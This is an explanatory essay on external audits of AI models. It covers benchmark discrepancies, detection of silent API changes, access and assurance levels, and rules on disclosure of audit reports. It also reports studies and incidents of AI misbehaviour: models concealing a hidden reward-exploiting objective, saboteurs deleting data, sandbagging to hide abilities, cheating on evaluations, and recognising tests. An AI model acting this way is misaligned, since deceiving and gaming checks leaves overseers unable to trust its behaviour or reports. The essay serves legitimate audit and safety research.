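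GLM-5.2's scores also varied on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit known software flaws. CAISI's assessment of the model reported a score of 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points. In the joint report on Kimi K3 later that month, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. Neither report explains the difference, which could come from chance or from changes in the setup. The difference is too small to matter much, but two auditors who compute the fingerprint of the same file should get identical results.

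The choice of tests matters more. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse there than even Opus 4.6. A private benchmark is better protected against inflated scores because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, but it is also harder for outsiders to check.

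CAISI (2026) found a similar gap when it evaluated another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but more like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

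pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results and puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, each with a margin of 28. The gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). The score is a reasonable summary, but it assumes a single number can describe a model's ability at everything from mathematics to cybersecurity. A model could be unusually good at one dangerous thing and still have an unremarkable overall score.

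A model can also reach correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened when the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.2's successor. In one of its own evaluations, Z.ai restricted which websites the model could reach to prevent cheating, according to its notes on the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Publishing the weights doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to examine how the model reached its answers.

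Whether the claim "GLM-5.2 refuses malicious requests" is true depends on who is running the model and how. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cybersecurity requests in one of CAISI's tests. But CAISI warned that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so the test measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. CAISI tested neither a version with the safeguards removed nor Z.ai's own online service, and it cautioned that results on that service might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

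Closed models have the same ambiguity. An auditor of Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 would need to say which model a result applies to, since their safeguards differ.

CAISI audited a model, GLM-5.2, but not how Z.ai trains its models or supervises their use inside the company. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on cybersecurity, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI had no developer's figures to check in those areas. If Z.ai published a risk report like Anthropic's, outsiders could test many of its statements about the model without Z.ai's permission, but they would need the company's help to check statements about its staff, security or unreleased models.

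### Changes after an audit

Users of VeraCrypt 1.18 can move to a newer version with a different number, but 1.18 itself will always have the flaws that Quarkslab found in it. Open weights are similar. AISI points out that a provider cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model once people are using it.

Developers release new versions, sometimes under confusingly similar names. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking lists scores of 25.4% for DeepSeek's R1 and 44.6% for a later version, R1-0528, on a benchmark of real software problems. An audit of "DeepSeek R1" would mislead readers who applied it to the wrong version. New versions can also arrive quickly. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 37 days after CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2.

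The provider of a closed service can change the model without changing its name or the address customers send text to, and customers cannot see what produces the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may modify models to improve safety, cut costs or change their infrastructure, often without notice. These are mostly good reasons, but after such a change, an auditor's measurements may no longer describe what customers are using.

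*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, presents a statistical test for whether an online service has changed the model it offers. The test compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model and checks whether they differ by more than chance would allow. The researchers applied it to nine commercial services that ran four of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

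*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a later method that needs fewer answers from the service, which charges for each one. For every prompt, the method takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then works out where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. If its answers cluster at some ranks over many prompts, the service differs from the trusted copy, possibly because of compression, further training, hidden instructions or a different model. The test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest provider could treat them differently.

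According to *DiFR* (2025), these tests verify that a service's answers are "statistically consistent" with those of the trusted model. This is weaker than a matching fingerprint, because a small sample could miss a small difference. Zhu and colleagues' test also needs full access to a trusted copy, which outsiders do not have for a closed model.

Auditors could instead save some of the service's answers at the time of the audit and compare them with later ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to do this called B3IT. The method searches for prompts on which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters the mix of answers, then sends those prompts repeatedly. It needs only the service's output. In tests on models with small, known changes, it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of this kind. At that price, an auditor could afford to monitor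 a service continuously.

But an alarm shows only that something has changed. It could be a harmless adjustment to the servers or a serious loss of safeguards, and an auditor would have to run the original tests again to find out which. Some important changes might also never set off the alarm. If a developer weakened a filter that acts only on dangerous requests, the answers to harmless test prompts might stay the same. And nobody could learn from a model's answers that the company had started using it for riskier work internally.

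### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues argue that an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it holds. A finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption stopped being true.

Auditors would periodically assess in depth the things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of an online service.

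METR could easily write some of its conclusions in this form. Its agreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's record of public use without a major incident, so METR could have stated that the conclusion would lapse if one occurred. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August after disclosures of incidents. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, an outside conclusion that relied on the absence of such incidents would have lapsed without Anthropic having to revise its report.

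The conditions for a finding to expire would be hard to set. METR's review of the section on automated research took nine weeks, so if findings expired after any change to the model or its safeguards, some would expire before publication. Readers would soon learn to ignore the expiry notices. If only important changes counted, someone would have to decide which those were, and often only the developer would know that a change had happened.

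As a workable compromise, the auditor might name the few tests and company practices a conclusion most depends on. The developer would have to report changes to those practices, and someone independent would rerun the tests after each significant update. The conclusion would remain valid through routine maintenance but lapse if a test result moved outside a range the auditor had set in advance. This would cost more than a single audit, because the auditor would have to be available and paid for as long as the developer wanted to rely on the conclusion.

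## What the auditor can see, and what a clean result shows

A developer may give outside reviewers of a closed AI model access to anything from a customer's chat window to the company's internal records. That access affects what the reviewers can find and how much a reader should conclude when they find nothing.

### Degrees of access

At the lowest level of access, an auditor uses the model as a customer would, with the developer's safety filters in place. If the model fails at a dangerous task, the auditor can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent the auditor from repeating a test often enough to get reliable statistics.

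A developer can improve on this by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor can then measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Access to the chain of thought helps the auditor distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back. All of this is still black-box access, because the auditor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

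Grey-box access reveals some of the model's workings. The auditor may see the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text, which reduces the number of repetitions needed to estimate how often it gives a certain answer. The auditor may also be allowed to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes while it works on an answer).

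A company's training records can suggest which dangerous subjects a model has learned about, and interviews with its staff can reveal whether they follow the written rules. An auditor with only the complete weights would learn little about either.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combined model access, information and time into three proposed Access Levels for outside evaluators:

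- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access to several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, with the chain of thought and the option to turn filters off. They get limited information about training and testing, and at least 20 working days. They can offer basic assurance, but will probably find only obvious problems.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access and a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests. Evaluators can design tests for the particular model and put its safeguards under more pressure.
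- **AL3** adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data, the company's full internal test reports and more than 20 working days. Evaluators can estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities more accurately and check the results the company has reported.

Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers. AL3 was still experimental in January 2026, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They warned that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find through prompts, even for someone who has read all the documents. An evaluator with only a week also doesn't have time to read many documents.

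### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AAL) of Brundage and colleagues, also from January 2026, start instead with how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors work from | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access and the company's own statements | In three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
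| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | They reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
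| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of, compromised hardware suppliers |

AAL-1 was the highest level in existing practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible, but suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, used interviews and internal data as an AAL-2 audit would, but did not test the unreleased models.

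Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost at least three times as much as OSTIF's average audit.

Auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word, and at AAL-2 they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. Someone who reads only that a company "passed an audit" probably wouldn't guess this. Quarkslab had a much narrower task, but it didn't have to trust IDRIX about what VeraCrypt's code contained.

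### What developers have granted

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, compared what eight developers had allowed outside testers to do by late 2025, based partly on the companies' answers to a survey. The table combines its findings with those of Charnock and colleagues on how long testers had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Developer and model | Longest testing period | Versions available to testers |
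|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Early versions from before release |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Early and near-final versions, including helpful-only or base models without filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview version with filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model without filters |
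| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only or base model without filters |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. All the access in the table is black-box. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers less time than that, Google DeepMind may have, and xAI says it gave more.

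Charnock and colleagues thought that no developer had given outsiders more than 20 working days, but xAI's survey answer implies that it gave more than 25. xAI did not name its testers, so nobody can check this with them.

In 2026, METR got deeper access than this. It had access to four developers' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and from October it had access inside Anthropic. Government institutes sometimes had less access. For example, they could run only limited tests of Kimi K3 before its release.

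### Looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes an "auditing game" meant to find out how much deeper access helps. In the game, one group plants a problem in a model and another looks for it.

The planted problem involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic trained a model to exploit quirks in these programs, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films, even when doing so didn't help the user. Anthropic then trained the model to conceal this behavior.

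Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data. Four teams are too few to measure how much this extra access helped, because teams also differ in skill, and a team that has learned the objective can't repeat the investigation.

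Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). An agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate the model's activations into terms an auditor can understand. An agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early theory, so Anthropic ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

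The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning, and an ordinary customer has neither. This supports the case for deep access, though a single agent with deep access usually failed. The true success rates might be even lower, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted a similar objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. After they trained it to resist questioning, an automated questioner almost never got it to reveal the objective. Two other black-box methods had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but almost never on the Llama model.

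The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the copy that appeared when it exploited the quirks. They did not run a new game with human teams, so they could not say whether the pattern would have led an auditor to the answer.

A larger experiment had less favourable results for white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

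With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The white-box tools helped a little with the models that were easiest to audit, but one of them cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

White-box access can't make an auditor worse off in principle, since the auditor could ignore it. In practice, the investigator sometimes hardly used its tools, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from good evidence. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and skilled people might have done better. Still, full access doesn't guarantee a good audit. iSEC had all of TrueCrypt's source code and missed the serious flaw that Forshaw found.

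### When an audit finds nothing

A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the audit would probably have found a problem if there had been one. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a serious problem. Let *d* be the chance that the audit detects the problem if it exists, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a clean result, the probability of a serious problem is

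p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

**The numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of a serious problem before anyone audits it.

| Chance of detecting a real problem (*d*) | Chance of a false alarm (*f*) | Chance of a serious problem after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 0% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

The first three audits could all end with the same report, "we found no serious problems", but that report should greatly reassure a reader if it comes from the first audit and hardly change anyone's mind if it comes from the third. In the last row, the auditor is as likely to raise an alarm about a safe model as about a dangerous one, so a clean result is no evidence about whether the model is safe.

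A second audit helps most when it looks in different places from the first. Suppose there is a 10% risk of a problem, and each of two audits has a 50% chance of detecting it and no false alarms. If their chances of missing it are independent, two clean results reduce the risk to 2.7%. If both have the same blind spots, the risk stays at 5.3%, the level after one clean audit, however many times auditors repeat the work. Quarkslab's audit of VeraCrypt shared a blind spot with the earlier audit because it copied that audit's exclusion of the Mac and Linux versions.

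Nobody knows the value of *d* for an audit of a frontier model, but planting problems and counting how many of them auditors find gives a rough estimate. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used this method to test a light version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones.

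An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost among thousands of others. An outside reviewer who received only Anthropic's averages would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

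These saboteurs were not trained to avoid detection. The auditors had a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). "Sandbagging" means that a model hides its abilities during a test. A team from the AI Security Institute and other organisations built five models, two of which sandbagged, and deliberately made all five confusing to audit.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them, and classified one correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours with training allowed, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. The total of 240 hours is about what Quarkslab's auditors spent on VeraCrypt.

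Training a model on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer worried about hidden abilities could therefore use this method to remove any sandbagging without knowing whether there had been any.

The two experiments are too small to give a reliable detection rate, and Taylor and colleagues' test resembles a developer trying to fool its auditors more than a problem that arises by accident. But together the experiments suggest that a clean result is good evidence against open sabotage and much weaker evidence against a model that is hiding something. METR had the same doubt about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

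Auditors could help readers by reporting how many planted problems their methods caught. Quarkslab didn't do this in its VeraCrypt audit, but the code stayed public, so other people could keep looking, and they found problems Quarkslab had missed. When an audit of a closed model ends, most outsiders cannot continue it.

### Models that recognise tests

VeraCrypt's source code doesn't change when an auditor examines it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its faults are harder to find, and more tests of the same kind don't help because the model can recognise those too.

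More realistic tests might help, but they require access that outsiders rarely have. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, researchers gave an automated auditor materials from real deployments, including instructions and code. The average realism score of its tests rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models cheated about as often as before. Perhaps the models had not been behaving better in the unrealistic tests, or perhaps the new tests were still not realistic enough.

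Treutlein and colleagues also depended on internal material. Their saboteurs misbehaved mainly in Anthropic's own work and some other programming tasks, and behaved normally elsewhere. An outsider without realistic examples of that work could have tested them for a long time and seen nothing wrong.

### Answers taken on trust

Reviewers also have to rely on facts that only the company knows. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is worth having, but METR could not use it to check those results.

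A company can also mislead an auditor by mistake, as Anthropic did when it gave METR a wrong answer about the chain of thought in Opus 4. If a clean result depends on ten answers from the company and the auditor can check only one, the auditor may be much less likely to detect a problem than its technical work suggests.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could sample records at random instead of accepting the company's selection, compare public documents with private ones, and offer employees a protected way to report concerns. They also suggest that auditors could track the company's use of computing power to see whether it has trained models it did not mention. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

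That last proposal would cost almost nothing and require no new technology. It would also stop a company from improving its result by withholding evidence. But some reasons for withholding it are good, so someone would have to judge the company's reason.

### Why developers limit access

The most serious objection to deep access is that someone could steal the model's weights. A thief could then run the model without paying for its development and try to remove its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps this and other risks. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

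They rate the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read the weights and medium when evaluators can only send prompts, since a competitor can still use a model's answers to train an imitation. They consider permission to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall. Access to training data carries a high risk of a different sort, because the data could help a rival work out how the developer built the model.

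Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples do not involve evaluators. One that comes close is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Attackers have also stolen one of METR's access keys, but it only gave access to public models.

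An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets or know-how from one to another. The law also limits access. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law protects some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. User privacy is especially awkward because records of real conversations would make tests more realistic but contain things users never agreed to show an auditor.

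Most of the proposed replies change how auditors get access, so that developers need not reduce it:

- **Weights** can stay on the developer's servers while auditors run agreed analyses through an interface. Nobody could then repeat what happened with LLaMA simply by passing on a copy.
- **Confidential documents** can stay in a reading room at the company, or on devices that the company monitors. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.
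- **Accounts** can expire automatically, and different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that no single person or stolen password reveals everything.
- **User records** and other very sensitive material could go to an AI system that summarises or analyses them for the auditors, who would never see the originals. The auditors would then have to trust the summaries.

A more ambitious idea is to use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an auditor could test a developer's model without seeing the model itself or revealing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

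These replies seem to answer much of the security case against giving auditors access, at least for access short of changing the model. Security is an even weaker reason to refuse a third week of testing or an interview with the safety team, since neither gives anyone a copy of the weights. The objection to those is that developers have to find staff to support the auditors, and a longer audit can delay a release or end up covering a version that the company has since changed.

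Proposals still conflict over whether developers should see evaluators' prompts. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' sessions logged and reviewed to prevent theft, and they want developers to check the prompts for suspicious patterns. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe, because a company that knows the questions can train its next model to pass. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they did not log or keep outside testers' prompts and answers, which protects the tests but makes misuse harder to trace. A neutral organisation could keep the logs instead and open them only if someone had reason to suspect a leak.

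## Who decides whether an audit happens and what is published

Mounir Idrassi, VeraCrypt's developer, welcomed the audit that OSTIF arranged with Quarkslab, but Quarkslab could have downloaded the public code and audited it without his permission. An auditor can look inside a closed AI model only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to give access.

### Consent

Developers of public code have little say in whether anyone audits it. TrueCrypt's auditors continued even after its developers had abandoned the program. They were also able to audit it under its licence, which Böck notes contained very unusual conditions and was not considered free by the Free Software Foundation. Ada Logics and CAISI also didn't need anyone's consent to examine public AI code and weights.

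Outsiders need the developer's consent for nearly any access to a closed model beyond what customers get. A developer can therefore prevent a deep audit by doing nothing, and the public may never learn that anyone asked for one. With an open-source program, anyone can try to raise money for an audit, as Matthew Green did for TrueCrypt.

Because reviews require the company's consent, the published ones are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies that expect to do badly have the most reason to refuse. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting in reviewers who then criticised it, and a company with no published reviews might have done worse.

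### OSTIF's disclosure policy

While Quarkslab was finishing its report, OSTIF said on its website that VeraCrypt's developers already had the preliminary results. OSTIF would publish nothing until the developers were confident they had fixed all the bugs, so that a repaired version would be available on the day the flaws became public. OSTIF, Quarkslab and VeraCrypt would then release the results simultaneously on their websites.

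OSTIF also had a policy of not handling details of flaws that have no fix yet, known as "zero days". This freed it from liability if such a flaw leaked, and let developers and donors trust that it was not misusing or selling what the auditors found. Unrepaired flaws in encryption software can be worth a lot of money, so a small fund is probably wise not to handle them. In practice, OSTIF did see the VeraCrypt report before publication.

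Amir Montazery of OSTIF writes that the organization publishes all its audit reports free of charge. Under this policy, a developer can influence when a report appears but has no right to stop its publication.

However, a slow developer can delay publication. OSTIF's notice gave no deadline, and publication depended on whether the developers felt confident. A developer who was short of time or embarrassed could withhold the results for months while people kept using a program that the auditors knew was flawed. A fund that avoids looking at unfixed flaws also can't easily judge whether the delay is reasonable.

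OSTIF did not apply the policy literally to VeraCrypt. If it had required a fix for every old problem before publication, it might still be withholding the report.

If auditors find a way around a deployed AI model's safeguards, the case for waiting to publish is strong, because attackers could exploit the information before the developer responds. The case is much weaker when the finding is a bad argument in a risk report. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, for example, was embarrassing but could not have helped an attacker.

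### The study BSI kept for nine years

Germany's information security agency, BSI, withheld its 2010 study of TrueCrypt even though the developers had not asked it to. BSI's documents support Böck's account.

BSI's *Untersuchung TrueCrypt Arbeitspaket 3 Angriffsszenarien und Bedrohungsanalyse* (2010), the part of the study on attack scenarios and threats, is dated 16 November 2010. Its cover is marked for official use only, the lowest German level of secrecy, and has a later note lifting that restriction. BSI (2019) granted a freedom of information request on 14 November 2019, almost nine years later, and attached five documents. This fits Böck's account that BSI first released parts two to six and told the applicant not to publish them, citing copyright.

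Part one was missing, and so was a part seven that part four mentioned. Another applicant asked for all seven parts by number on 13 December, and BSI (2019) sent them three days later. BSI added that it had no findings on whether TrueCrypt had contained a backdoor. By 22 January 2020 BSI no longer treated the study as private. In a letter of that date, published on FragDenStaat, it referred yet another applicant to the copies on that website.

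Yet BSI had published its other TrueCrypt study in 2015, while still keeping this one to itself.

Even if the developer doesn't control publication, whoever commissioned the audit may be able to keep the report secret, so OSTIF's commitment to publish its audits matters as much as its independence from developers. A government institute that audits AI models would need a similar commitment, because it may have its own reasons to withhold reports.

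### Four powers over the report

An AI developer that agrees to an audit may keep up to four powers over what the auditor publishes:

- correcting facts
- removing sensitive details
- delaying publication
- vetoing the report.

Letting the developer correct facts does little harm if the auditor has the final say on the wording. A veto does the most harm, because the developer can see the result before deciding whether to allow publication. The power to delay publication becomes a veto in practice if it has no time limit.

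OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, who sign nondisclosure agreements. One excerpt lets testers use their work in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, it discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing first.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond. On paper, OpenAI holds all four powers over a tester who signs the clause.

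The definition of confidential information covers models that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed date of publication, everything those models produce, and any work the tester creates by using them. Results from a model that OpenAI keeps for internal use would therefore remain confidential. So, apparently, would results from a special version without safeguards, even after the ordinary version is released. These results often reveal the most about how dangerous a model could be. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too.

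One excerpt has less restrictive terms. The duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover research results from versions that the public can use. But few people would still be using the model after two years.

OpenAI has approved some substantial publications. It lists METR's report on GPT-5, a report on its o1 model by the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5. Outsiders can't tell whether it has ever refused to approve one.

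OpenAI's later guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), covers how to design tests and check that the results are valid. It recommends that evaluators report the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget, the methods and the validity checks, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It does not specify who decides what counts as a concern, and it sets no terms for corrections, delays or vetoes.

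METR has worked both with and without a developer's veto.

| Arrangement | Correcting facts | Removing details | Delaying | Vetoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeraCrypt audit | Developer reviewed drafts | A few problems in an excluded tool went only to the developer | Until the developers were confident of the fixes | Not part of OSTIF's policy |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | Yes | Yes | No deadline for approval | Yes, by refusing written approval |
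| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic saw drafts | Yes | Possible through the veto | Yes |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Companies commented on a draft | Non-public facts only | Until a company approved its facts for release | No, but a company could withdraw before approving them |

### When redaction is justified

Some findings are dangerous to publish. According to OpenAI's guidance, the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. The public has good reason to know that such an attack existed and how much expertise it took to find, but does not need the pattern itself. An auditor can often publish this kind of information while withholding the dangerous details.

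Auditors also have reason to keep test questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench, so that later models cannot learn the answers. The public report can still describe the kinds of tasks and the scoring method.

Sam McCandlish's argument that details would help other laboratories go faster is harder to assess. If faster progress is dangerous, that is a safety reason for secrecy. But a company would want to hide the same details from competitors even if it had no interest in safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made a particular redaction for safety or for competitive reasons.

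METR partly addresses all these concerns by telling readers whether a redaction affected its conclusion. Readers then know whether they are missing something important without learning the developer's secret.

An example in OpenAI's guidance shows how much omitting a single detail from a report can matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a "time horizon" of about 13 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take a person that long at a given level of reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

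In the other example, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score might lead to its losing abilities or not being released. The model scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. However, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of those from a comparison condition. If a developer had removed the 52% figure as confidential, readers would have trusted the scores far too much.

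In a case like that, a warning that a redaction affected the reviewer's conclusion is useful, but the reviewer should also say in which direction. Readers could then learn that the missing evidence makes a model look less safe without learning what the evidence is. For this to work, the contract has to guarantee the reviewer's right to make such a statement and bar the developer from editing it.

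### Illinois: a compulsory audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

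These companies can no longer refuse an audit, but each still chooses and hires its own auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. OpenAI says it already follows this fee rule with its assessors.

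The Act does not require companies to change the auditors they hire. Polluting plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors, but had to replace them after three years.

The company must give auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may make them read documents on its premises, restrict their note-taking and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. The Act does not explicitly give auditors the right to test a model. An auditor could argue that testing is reasonably necessary, but a company might reply that a model is not among the "materials".

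The audit's scope is a more serious limitation. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and related publications. A company writes its own framework, so it could pass by making modest commitments and keeping them. METR instead asks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk.

The auditor may still be able to address that question. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor would have to examine the evidence to judge whether it was reasonable to call a risk "low". Nobody knows yet whether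 auditors will read their duties so broadly.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the methods. It must also name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so it has no veto and, once it has the report, can delay publication only briefly.

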